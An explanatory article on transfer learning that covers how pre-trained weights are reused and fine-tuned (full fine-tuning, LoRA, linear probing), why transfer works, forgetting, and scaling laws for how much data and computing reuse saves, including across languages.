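# Transfer learning by reusing pre-trained weights: what it saves, and whether bias and safety carry over

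## What does it mean to reuse a trained model's weights?

In transfer learning, a developer uses what a machine learning model has learned on one task to train a model for another task faster or better. The most common form today reuses the weights of a neural network, the type of program behind image classifiers, translation systems and chatbots. Weights are the adjustable numbers in which the network stores what it has learned. Instead of starting from random weights, a developer can copy those of a trained network and continue training on the new task. This usually takes far less data and computing, but the new model also starts out with whatever the old one had learned, including things nobody wanted.

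### Weights, loss and random starting values

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, often called neurons. Each unit combines the signals from the layer before and sends a result on. A weight is the strength of one connection between units. Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that the first layers of an image network may learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. These detectors emerge as training adjusts the weights, without anyone writing them by hand.

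Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, where lower is better. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a chest X-ray and outputs a probability p that it shows pneumonia. The loss is −w₊ log p if the X-ray is labelled "pneumonia" and −w₋ log(1 − p) if it is not. Without the multipliers w₊ and w₋, an output of 0.9 for a patient with pneumonia gives a loss of about 0.1, and an output of 0.1 gives about 2.3, so confident mistakes produce a much larger loss. To correct for the rarity of pneumonia, w₊ is the share of healthy cases in the training set and w₋ is the share of pneumonia cases, which stops the network from scoring well by calling everyone healthy.

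An algorithm then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Rajpurkar and colleagues did this with 16 images at a time. They cut the step size by a factor of ten whenever the loss on a separate set of validation images stopped falling, and kept the version of the network with the lowest validation loss.

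Without transfer, training starts from random weights, usually small ones. *Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (Zoph, Yuret and colleagues, 2016) used a range from −0.08 to +0.08. The weights have to differ because units that start out identical receive identical adjustments and never learn different functions. At this stage, the network produces noise, and it must learn everything from the training data.

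### From photographs to X-rays

CheXNet's 121-layer network started instead from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet has nothing to do with medicine; Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, count 118 of its categories as dogs. Sorting the photographs is called the source task, and finding pneumonia is the target task. The first, large training run is called pre-training, and it produces the base model. CheXNet is a derived model. In work on translation, Zoph and colleagues and others call these models the parent and the child.

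The procedure has four steps. First, someone trains a network on the source task. Second, the developer copies its weights. Third, if the new task calls for a different kind of answer, the developer replaces the last layer with a new one. For example, an ImageNet network has one output for each category of photograph, but Rajpurkar and colleagues needed a single output for pneumonia, and later 14 outputs for 14 chest conditions. Fourth, the developer fine-tunes the network by further training some or all of the copied weights on the target data, which in the pneumonia case was 98,637 X-rays. A language model often needs no new last layer, since its answer to a new task is still text.

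The new data may also need to be adjusted to suit the old network. Rajpurkar and colleagues shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and rescaled its brightness using the average and spread of pixel values in the ImageNet photographs.

CheXNet became well known because it beat the average of four radiologists on a test of 420 X-rays. It scored 0.435 to their 0.387 on F1, which combines the share of true cases a reader catches with the share of the reader's alarms that are right. Rajpurkar and colleagues did not report results for the same network trained from random weights, so the score doesn't show how much, if at all, pre-training on photographs helped.

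### How much of the old model to change

Developers have several ways to adapt a base model, and they differ mainly in how many of its numbers they let move.

Prompting leaves all the weights unchanged. The user puts instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, into the model's input. CheXNet can't take a prompt, but someone could show a general-purpose model a few labelled X-rays and ask about another. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, performs tolerably from a few examples in the prompt but significantly better after fine-tuning.

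Frozen-feature transfer trains only the last layer and holds everything else fixed. *Enhancing Transfer Learning with Flexible Nonparametric Posterior Sampling* (2024) calls it linear probing, another common name. The old network turns each image into a list of features, and the last layer learns how much each feature counts towards the new answer. In a network of CheXNet's design with a single output, that means learning 1,025 numbers out of about seven million. *Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification via Deep Learning* (2022) describes an approach of this kind, in which frozen ImageNet layers extract the features and only the end of the network is retrained on X-rays. Developers can also freeze some layers and train the rest. Zoph and colleagues, whose parent and child models both translated into English, kept the parent's English word representations fixed and let most of the remaining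 weights change.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the base weights stay fixed. The best-known type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), so the model computes with W₀ + BA. Training changes only B and A, which together hold r(d + k) numbers, compared with d × k in W₀. For a GPT-3 matrix with 12,288 rows and columns, setting r to 4 means training 98,304 numbers instead of about 151 million. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base model before the first training step.

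For GPT-3, LoRA shrank the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions would take up 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Other settings of LoRA train somewhat more weights; *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives a figure of 37.7 million for GPT-3, about 0.02% of the total. After training, a developer can add BA to W₀, so that the model runs exactly as fast as before, and can subtract it again to recover the base model. Training so few weights can still change the model's behaviour substantially, because BA affects every input that passes through the matrix.

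Full fine-tuning, used for CheXNet, allows every weight to change. This is manageable for a network of seven million weights, but *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026), from MBZUAI, the AI university in Abu Dhabi, calls it impractical in many cases for current models with tens of billions.

Continued pre-training also usually changes every weight, and it takes longer. The developer resumes the original kind of training on a large body of new text, such as medical journals or computer code. For a language model, this typically means training it to predict the next word. The developer often then fine-tunes the model on a specific task.

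Hu and colleagues found that LoRA adapters matched or outperformed full fine-tuning on the models they tried, but later results are mixed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reviews several comparisons, including a test on more than 100 language tasks in which LoRA averaged 1.96 points lower. It also cites a 2024 experiment in which Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on code and mathematics. Adapters of ordinary size (r of 16 or 64) did worse than full fine-tuning in both continued pre-training and instruction tuning. Raising r to 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pre-training.

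The amount of new material probably explains much of this. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* notes that leading models have a trillion or more weights, while the datasets used in later training are much smaller. It argues that it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to record what a gigabit or a megabit of data can teach. On that view, a small adapter has enough capacity for a narrow task but not for a new body of knowledge. Settings also matter. A Hugging Face guide, also called *LoRA Without Regret*, reports the lab's finding that LoRA can match full fine-tuning when the developer configures it correctly. Alderete and colleagues list several configuration mistakes, such as adapting too few layers or choosing a poor step size.

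### Copying outputs instead of weights

Distillation, which is easy to confuse with weight reuse, trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, without copying the teacher's weights. A hospital could run thousands of unlabelled X-rays through CheXNet, record the probabilities, and train a smaller network of a different design to reproduce them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which used the written reasoning of its large R1 model to fine-tune smaller ones. They point out that distillation can spread abilities even from models whose owners keep the weights private, because it requires only their outputs.

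In practice, weight reuse and distillation often occur together. The student in a distillation run is frequently a pre-trained model, so it inherits traits through both its starting weights and the teacher's answers. Anyone who wants to know where a trait came from has to separate these two sources.

### A short history

*Adaptive Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) traces research on transfer back to the 1970s. In *Direct Transfer of Learned Information Among Neural Networks* (1991), Pratt, Mostow and Kamm moved weights from small speech-recognition networks into larger ones and cut training time by up to a factor of ten. A year later, in *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*, Pratt gave the example of reusing a recogniser for American speakers on British ones, and noted that simply copying the weights often worked worse than starting from random ones. She found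 the same in her own tests. The cause was large weights left over from the source task, which the training algorithm of the day changed very slowly even when they were useless for the new task. In one small simulation, a network with a large leftover weight needed about 3,100 passes through the data, compared with about 600 from random values and 390 when Pratt first shrank the weights that did not help with the target data. Researchers now call it negative transfer when reused weights give a worse result than training from scratch.

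In the same decade, Rich Caruana took a similar approach, training one network on several related tasks at once so that learning from each could help with the others. Reuse became routine only after ImageNet. *Pre-Trained Models* (2021) describes how a large labelled dataset and a good network design led to many pre-trained image models, and *Machine Learning* (2025) mentions that a network trained on pictures of animals can be reused to analyse particle tracks from a physics detector. Around 2018, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT brought reuse to language. They were pre-trained to predict missing or upcoming words in ordinary text, which needs no human labels, and one pre-trained model could then be used for question answering, sentence classification and many other tasks. Both relied on the plain copying that had failed for Pratt, but with far bigger networks and far more source data.

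### Assistants are derived models too

Today's chatbots are made the same way. Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but no set way of responding. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training starts from the base model's weights and turns the model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on chosen examples, then reward outputs that people prefer and penalise ones they do not. Some of this work is safety fine-tuning, which includes training the model to refuse harmful requests.

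Reuse rarely stops after one step. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that when developers publish a model's weights, others can reuse, modify or adapt the model. MBZUAI advises anyone building a language application to start from one of these models, since there is little need to build one from scratch, and a very large number of derived models are now in circulation. A company that fine-tunes a published assistant on its own documents is using that assistant as its base model, so it also starts with the assistant's refusal behavior.

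### Biases and safety properties

A bias here is either a systematic dependence on a feature that should be irrelevant or unequal performance across groups of people. Salman and colleagues describe image models that rely on an object's texture or background, and face-recognition systems whose accuracy varies with skin colour. An X-ray classifier would have a bias if its pneumonia score depended on the typeface of the hospital's label. (Engineers also use "bias" for a constant that a unit adds to its input, which is unrelated.) Researchers measure intrinsic bias in the base model and downstream bias in how the adapted model performs its task. Bias transfer, a term from Salman and colleagues, is the tendency of a base model's biases to persist after adaptation.

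A safety property is a tendency that developers have deliberately trained into a model, such as refusing to help with a weapon. The usual test is to send the model harmful requests and measure the share it carries out, which is its harmful-compliance rate. Safety papers mostly call this the attack success rate, but Salman and colleagues use that name for the share of correctly classified images that a classifier gets wrong once they add a planted pattern. Such a pattern is a backdoor if training has tied it to a specific wrong behaviour.

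People who adapt a model generally want to remove its biases and keep its safety properties. Both depend on the same weights, which fine-tuning adjusts to reduce error on the target data, so any effect on either is a side effect. CheXNet's loss measures how well the model detects pneumonia, not how much it relies on texture. Similarly, when a company trains an assistant to process invoices, the loss doesn't measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests unless someone adds examples of refusal.

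## Why do weights learned on one task help with another?

Copied weights help partly because many tasks need the same early processing steps, and partly because training on a small dataset leaves much of what the base model learned in place. What remains can be useful or harmful, and a worked example with two weights shows why training treats both alike.

### General and specific layers

Image networks nearly always learn the same edge and colour detectors in their first layer, whatever photographs they train on. The last layer is specific to the categories of the source task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured where layers change from general to specific. They split ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of the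 A network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. If the new network performed as well on B as the one trained only on B, the copied layers were general enough for both tasks.

Layers 1 and 2 transferred from task A to task B with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy slipped at layer 3 and fell further after that, but specialisation was only part of the reason. Yosinski and colleagues also ran a control in which the frozen layers came from the B network itself, so the task never changed. The control's accuracy also dropped when the frozen layers ended in the middle of the network, especially at layers 4 and 5. Neighbouring layers had adapted to one another during the original training, and new upper layers couldn't relearn how to work with the lower ones while those stayed frozen. At layers 6 and 7 the control's accuracy had almost recovered,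 so the transfer loss there came mostly from features that suited A's categories better than B's.

Accuracy fell further when the tasks had less in common. With man-made objects in task A and natural ones in task B, it dropped by 25% when the most layers were transferred, compared with 8% when the classes were split at random. Features from a distant task still worked better than frozen random weights, which left the network close to guessing when three or more layers were frozen.

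When Yosinski and colleagues kept training the copied layers, the losses in accuracy disappeared. Networks that started from A were 1.6% more accurate on average than networks trained on B alone. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because controls with the same total training didn't show it. A shortage of data doesn't explain it either, since B had about 645,000 photographs.

Shared features explain only part of the benefit. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned ImageNet networks on photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays. In one test they cut the target images into blocks and shuffled them. In the extreme case they shuffled individual pixels, which destroys every shape but keeps the same pixel values. On photographs and clip art, the accuracy advantage shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if the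 network was reusing shape detectors. On sketches it showed no such decline. Pre-trained networks also kept learning quickly on shuffled images, while networks with random starting weights slowed down sharply. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that the weights also carry low-level statistics of images, which help training even when no visual features are left to reuse.

### The starting point as a prior

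A network with millions of weights can fit a few thousand examples in many ways. Training from random weights and training from copied ones may both bring the loss on those examples close to zero, so which solution the network reaches depends largely on where it started. The starting weights act like a prior in statistics, a belief held before seeing the evidence, because they continue to shape the network's behavior wherever the training data don't determine it.

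The simplest model in which to see this has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Write w·x for that sum, and let the loss on an example with correct answer y be ½(w·x − y)². The gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is then

(w·x − y) x.

The part in brackets is a single number, the error. So each training step adds some multiple of a target input to the weights, and the total change after any number of steps is a sum of such multiples. The set of all these sums is called the span of the inputs, and training cannot move the weights in any direction outside it. Salman and colleagues give the same argument for a linear classifier, whose gradient has the same form.

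Suppose the source task left the weights at (1, 2), and x₂ is zero in every target example. With input (1, 0), correct answer 3 and a step size of 0.5, the model outputs 1, which is 2 too low. The first step therefore adds 0.5 × 2 × (1, 0), and the weights become (2, 2). The next steps give (2.5, 2) and (2.75, 2), and training converges to (3, 2) without changing the second weight. A model that starts from (0, 0) ends at (3, 0) and fits the same data equally well.

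Which model is better depends on what x₂ means. Suppose x₁ is a shadow on a lung X-ray, x₂ is a rarer sign of pneumonia that is missing from a small target dataset, and the true rule is 3x₁ + 2x₂. For a patient with both signs, the right score is 5, which the fine-tuned model gives, while the model trained from scratch gives 3. If x₂ instead records the typeface of the hospital's label, which should not affect the score, the right score is 3, but the fine-tuned model still gives 5. The training steps are identical in both cases, but the leftover weight of 2 is useful knowledge in the first and a bias in the second.

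Target examples in which x₂ varies can correct this. Adding the input (1, 1) with the answer 3 forces the weights to (3, 0), but someone has to know that such examples are needed. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would also reduce the 2, whether it was useful or not. Salman and colleagues tested the argument on image classifiers, and a later section covers their results.

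### How similarity limits the saving

Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, start from the general version of this result. Let θ_S be the source weights and θ_T the weights that would solve the target task perfectly. If fine-tuning fits the target examples exactly, it ends at

P⊥θ_S + P∥θ_T,

where P∥ keeps the part of a vector inside the span of the target inputs and P⊥ keeps the part outside. In the example this is (0, 2) + (3, 0). The expected squared error on new target data is ‖Σ^½ P⊥(θ_T − θ_S)‖², where Σ describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. Only the difference between the tasks in directions that the training examples missed can cause an error, and only if new inputs vary there. The typeface bias therefore costs nothing as long as every test image comes from the same hospital, and a developer who tests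 only on those images won't find it.

To see how many examples fine-tuning needs, Shachaf and colleagues separate the m directions in which target inputs vary most from all the others. With high probability, the error is at most

2g³‖D_top‖²/λₘ² + 2g‖D_rest‖².

D_top and D_rest are the parts of θ_T − θ_S in those two groups of directions, and λₘ is the variance along the weakest of the top m. The factor g measures how poorly the sample reflects the true variation of the inputs, and with enough examples it shrinks like 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of examples then cuts the first term to an eighth but the second only to a half. Differences between the tasks therefore take fewer examples to correct in directions where the inputs vary a lot than in directions where they vary little. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs, where source and target differed only in the 50 directions of greatest variance,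 the error fell to zero well before the number of examples reached 1,000.

Shachaf and colleagues also tested the bound on real data. They trained models to tell one pair of handwritten digits apart, then fine-tuned them on another pair. With 10 target examples, the bound accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy between pairs, compared with 69% for the plain distance between source and target weights. With 30 examples, the figures were closer, at 69% and 62%.

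In a network of several linear layers, however, fine-tuning changes the size of the part outside the span, though not its direction. By Shachaf and colleagues' formula, two layers would turn the example's (1, 2) into about (3, 2.7), and the limit of infinitely many layers would give (3, 6). The result in the limit is ideal if the target task is a scaled-up version of the source task, because a single example is then enough. But if the second weight is a bias, fine-tuning has tripled it without any data about it.

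### Staying nearby, in few directions

Real networks aren't linear, so no exact rule predicts where fine-tuning will end, but experiments show that it usually ends near the base model. Neyshabur and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same target task and tested mixtures (1 − λ)Θ + λΘ′ of their weights, with λ running from 0 to 1. If the loss rises sharply along the way, a barrier separates the two solutions. They found clear barriers between networks trained from scratch, even when both started from the same random values. They found none between two networks fine-tuned from the same base, and some of the mixtures worked slightly better than either network alone. The fine-tuned pairs also had more mistakes in common than the pairs trained from scratch. For clip art, the distance between the fine-tuned networks' weights was 178, compared with 822 for networks trained from scratch.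 The difference was much smaller for X-rays, where the distances were 200 and 255.

The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also explains that fine-tuning makes small changes to the weights and that the derived models stay in the base model's low-loss region. This is why developers can often average the weights of such models and get a working model.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that independently trained networks with up to a billion weights can also be connected by a low-loss path, after correcting for symmetries. For example, two units in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. So part of the barrier between separately trained networks comes from arranging similar contents differently, a mismatch that models derived from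 one base largely avoid. *Flat oceans* (2026) found low loss between most pairs of networks that branched off from one training run, but their outputs varied noticeably along the path. Networks in the same low-loss region can therefore behave differently, especially in ways the loss doesn't measure.

Fine-tuning can also work with very few adjustable numbers. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) trained only d numbers, used a fixed random projection to spread their effect over all the weights, and looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, needed 207 numbers to reach that mark when judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The older and smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608. Ninety percent isn't a very demanding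 mark on a yes-or-no task, where guessing already earns half the points or more. A more telling result is that the number needed for each new task kept falling as the researchers pre-trained a model for longer, even though pre-training did not include those tasks.

This finding led to LoRA, in which r sets the size of the adapter. When Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3 on turning questions into database queries, it scored 73.4% with r = 1 and 73.5% with r = 64. They also found that, along one update's main directions, the update had a size of 6.91 and the original weights had a size of 0.32. Random directions would have given 0.02 for the original weights, so the base model already had something in the update's directions, and adaptation seems to have amplified it about twentyfold. Hu and colleagues don't expect a small r to work for every task, and suggest that a task in a new language could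 need a much larger r. Low-rank updates may also differ in kind from full fine-tuning. *HEFT* (2025) describes 2024 research in which LoRA added strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, that resembled nothing in the base matrix.

### When the features move too

The two-weight model has fixed inputs, whereas full fine-tuning of a deep network also changes the features that reach the last layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, show that the span argument still applies. In a two-layer linear network, the gradient for the feature weights is a linear combination of target inputs. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features for inputs that resemble the target data and leaves them unchanged in directions the data don't cover. The last layer adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the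 unchanged ones.

Across ten image tests, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on images like the target data, and training only the last layer averaged 83%. On images from a different source, full fine-tuning averaged 59% and training only the last layer averaged 66%. Much of full fine-tuning's lower accuracy on those images comes from attaching a new last layer with random weights, because the pre-trained features change to fit it. Training that layer first and then the whole network beat ordinary full fine-tuning by 1 point on images like the target data and by 10 points on images from a different source. Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning could be more accurate on both when the pre-trained features were weaker or the two sets of images differed only slightly.

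### What changes inside a language model

Fine-tuning changes language models most near the output, much as the older image experiments would suggest. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and fine-tuned versions of several open models. In one with 32 billion weights, a score for how similar the two versions' internal representations were stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the end.

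But the layers that change most aren't necessarily the ones that matter most. When Zhao and colleagues put adapters only in a middle section of a 7-billion-weight model, it solved 37.5% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 28% with adapters in every layer. Adapters in only the last fifth of the layers did poorly. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) likewise found that weight changes in the middle layers tracked accuracy gains most closely. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found that the components driving performance on a task were largely unrelated to where representations shifted most.

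High overall similarity can also hide changes in narrower features. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, on four separate tasks. The model's internal activations kept a similarity of at least 0.96 to the original. Chopra then compared the models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many narrower features. After training on a reasoning task, the similarity of those features in a late layer was only 0.557, and some had no apparent connection to the task. Safety training departed from the usual pattern by disproportionately changing earlier layers. However, the autoencoder had learned its features from the original model, so part of the apparent change may reflect its poor fit to the fine-tuned one.

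### Forgetting

A derived model can lose abilities its base had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The two-weight example shows a mild case. Fine-tuning changed the model's score for the input (1, 0) from 1 to 3, which is wrong for the source task, while its score for (0, 1) stayed at 2. A training step on one input changes the output for another in proportion to how much the two inputs overlap.

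In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to facts. They trained a small language model on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers resembled those of only one group of the old biographies. Recall of the other group collapsed, then partly recovered even though the model never saw those biographies again, and later declined slowly. Their explanation is that all the people's representations share something, so early training steps push them all the same way, towards the new answers. The old facts become unreadable, but the differences between them survive. Once the model has learned the new facts, training undoes the shared shift because a layer holds the size of each representation constant. Changes specific to individual facts keep building up and do lasting damage. When the new answers resembled both old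 groups, recall of both simply declined.

Palit and colleagues also restored old facts in a pre-trained language model by removing a single direction from each weight update. An earlier study, listed in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), similarly found that fine-tuning skewed the model's inference of which task it was given without erasing the underlying ability. Mixing some of the original pre-training data into fine-tuning reduces forgetting, but *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) notes that developers can rarely do this because most of that data is proprietary.

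Newly trained behaviour can be equally shallow. *TuCo* (2025) describes experiments by Jain and colleagues on synthetic tasks, in which fine-tuning built thin "wrappers" around abilities from pre-training, usually in a small part of the network. A little more fine-tuning removed the wrappers and restored the original abilities.

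## How much data and computing does reuse save?

The saving depends first on who pays for pre-training. Suppose pre-training a base model costs P, adapting it to one task costs F, and training an equally good model for that task from random weights costs S. For n tasks, reuse costs P + nF and separate training costs nS, so reuse is cheaper overall once

n > P/(S − F).

If pre-training takes 1,000 units of computing (P), fine-tuning takes 1 unit per task (F) and training from scratch takes 21 units per task (S), reuse saves computing overall from the 51st task onward. Anyone who downloads published weights has a P of zero, so they save from the first task if F is smaller than S.

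Whether F is smaller than S depends mostly on the amount of target data. A developer with very little may be unable to match a fine-tuned model by training from scratch, however much computing they use, which makes S infinite. If target data is plentiful, S can fall to F or below, and then reuse never saves enough computing to offset the pre-training, no matter how many tasks share the model.

### Measuring the saving in data

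Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, worked out how much target data pre-training replaces. They trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from random weights, and others had first trained on 24 billion characters of ordinary text. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers asked how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it followed a simple formula:

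D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β.

D_F is the number of Python characters used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of weights, excluding those that encode vocabulary and position. For transfer from text to Python, k is 1.9 × 10⁴, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^α is about 9.7 and N^β is about 774, so D_T is about 1.4 × 10⁸ characters, or some 470 times the Python supplied. In Hernandez and colleagues' own graph of this case, the ratio is closer to 1,000. They fitted the formula to models and datasets spanning several orders of magnitude, so it can easily be off by a factor of two at any single point, and its multipliers are best treated as rough estimates.

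Both exponents are well below 1, so returns diminish quickly. Ten times as much Python raises D_T by only about half, and the multiplier falls from 470 to about 70. Ten times as many weights multiplies D_T by 2.4, roughly the effect of a hundredfold increase in Python. With a small, fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew, while pre-trained ones kept improving.

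The pre-training data also matters. When half of it was code in other programming languages, k rose to 2.1 × 10⁵ and α fell to 0.096, while β stayed at 0.38. In the example above, these values give about 5.5 × 10⁸ characters, nearly four times the figure for pre-training on text alone. Hernandez and colleagues had expected other programming languages to help more than they did.

Most of the benefit came from the text itself, not from the Python that web text happens to contain. At the start of fine-tuning, the larger models performed as if they had already seen an amount of Python equal to about 0.3% of their text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore mixed in another 0.3%. If the hidden Python had explained all of the benefit, the effective data should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold.

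The formula only holds when target data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most a tenth of the data a model of a given size needs to come within 1% of its best performance. In the same range, fine-tuning also takes less computing than training from scratch, if the computing used for pre-training isn't counted. With 300 million characters of Python, fine-tuned models clearly did better than models trained from scratch for the same amount of training. With about 30 times more Python, the most efficient runs of the two methods were about equal.

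They tested only one target, Python, and a larger base model doesn't transfer better in every field. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fits the same kind of formula to models that read electrical recordings of the heart. Fine-tuning saved data on all six tasks, but the exponent for model size was negative, which means smaller models saved relatively more.

### The transfer gap

The 2021 formula has no term for how long the base model trained. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, added one, using a form that earlier researchers had proposed for images:

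loss = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E.

Here p is the number of pre-training steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the loss that no training can remove. The exponents are unrelated to those above. The term A × p^−α shrinks towards zero as pre-training continues, but G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap, stays the same. Even after unlimited pre-training, the loss is G × f^−β above E, and only more fine-tuning data can reduce that excess.

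Barnett fine-tuned copies of a language model with 2.8 billion weights, saved at different points in its pre-training, in 750 runs on five datasets. The transfer gap, which reflects how much loss remains however long pre-training continues, was 0.166 for recent mathematics papers and 2.570 for an encyclopedia of invented people. At f = 1,000, where f is the amount of fine-tuning data, those gaps leave the loss about 0.11 and 1.10 above the minimum. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore spend it mainly on pre-training when the gap is small and on collecting target data when it is large.

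The gap is a poor measure of how similar two kinds of data are, though. The genome of a house cat, which has little in common with English, had a gap of only 0.548. Barnett attributes this to the genome having little structure for any model to learn, which also shows in its high E of 2.677. A set of company emails had a gap of 0.595, larger than that of the mathematics papers, even though the emails were in the pre-training data and the papers were too new to be included. Barnett didn't vary model size, so the study can't show whether larger models have smaller gaps.

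### Reuse across languages

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of measurements, from 774 training experiments. The models had 10 million to 8 billion weights and were trained on text in more than 400 languages and tested in 48. The paper covers which languages' training text improves results in other languages, how much data and computing one model needs to serve many languages, and when a single-language model does better trained from scratch than started from reused weights.

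To measure how much a source language helps a target language, they compared two models with 2 billion weights. One trained only on the target language, and the other on equal amounts of both. Let d be 42 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the first model, and let d′ be the number of tokens the bilingual model needed to reach the same loss on the target language. The transfer score is

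(2d − d′)/d.

A score of zero means that the bilingual model needed exactly 2d tokens. Half of those are in the target language, so the source language neither helped nor hurt. A positive score means that the source language helped, and a negative score means that it hurt.

Longpre and colleagues published scores for 1,444 pairs, covering every combination of 38 languages. In most pairs, the languages interfered with each other. The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script, which by the formula means a bilingual model needed about 12% more target text than a single-language model. For languages with different scripts, the average was −0.39, or about 20% more text. Sharing a language family also raised the score, but by less than sharing a script did. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a common script helps because the model can reuse the same pieces of words.

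Some language pairs helped each other, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Indonesian and Malay. English was among the five best source languages for 19 of the 30 targets in the main comparison, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Hebrew, less predictably, was among the best for 11. How much one language helped another barely predicted how much it was helped in return, with a correlation of −0.11 across all pairs. Languages with the same script and family, such as French and Spanish, usually affected each other similarly, while Chinese and Farsi did not.

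However, Longpre and colleagues directly measured only 80 to 90 of these scores, all among ten widely used languages. They estimated the rest by fine-tuning a multilingual model on one language at a time and recording how its loss on the others changed. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the measured scores. That is a good fit, but it is weaker evidence for languages unlike the ten, such as Urdu and Pashto, which the estimates show interfering with every other language. The measured scores also come from training on two languages at once rather than copying weights from one language to the next.

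Their formula for predicting loss also uses an exchange rate between languages. It counts text in the target language at full value, gives text in other languages a fitted weight, and discounts text the model has already seen. On multilingual models, the formula accounted for 98% of the variation in loss, compared with 64% for a standard formula that counts only target-language text. On language mixtures left out of the fitting, it accounted for 82%, compared with 70% for an earlier multilingual formula.

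Pre-training a shared model on more languages reduces the text needed for each one, but barely reduces the computation per language. Longpre and colleagues calculate that covering four times as many languages, without worsening performance in any of them, takes 1.4 times the weights and 2.74 times the tokens. Each language then needs 32% less text of its own. Because computation rises with weights multiplied by tokens, the total is about 3.8 times as high, and computation per language falls by only about 4%.

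### When training from scratch catches up

Longpre and colleagues also looked for the point at which training from scratch becomes better than reuse for someone who gets the base model free. They took multilingual models that had trained on a trillion tokens in about 420 languages, continued training each on a single language, and compared them with models trained on that language from scratch. The fine-tuned model was better at first, but at 2 billion weights, the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Longpre and colleagues have no clear explanation for the differences between languages.

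The crossover comes later for larger models. The computing needed to reach it grows with the number of weights to the power 1.65, so doubling a model's size roughly triples the computing needed. The number of tokens needed rises less, by a factor of about 1.6, because each token takes more computing in a larger model.

Few languages have that much text. The collection that Longpre and colleagues used holds 363 billion tokens of French but only 7.9 billion of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili. A developer training on Hindi would have to go through all of it at least 18 times to reach even the lower figure, and the crossover estimate doesn't account for repetition. So for most languages, fine-tuning is the better choice for anyone who can download a suitable model. The exact crossover depends on that model's mix of languages and how long it was pre-trained.

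### When pre-training gets in the way

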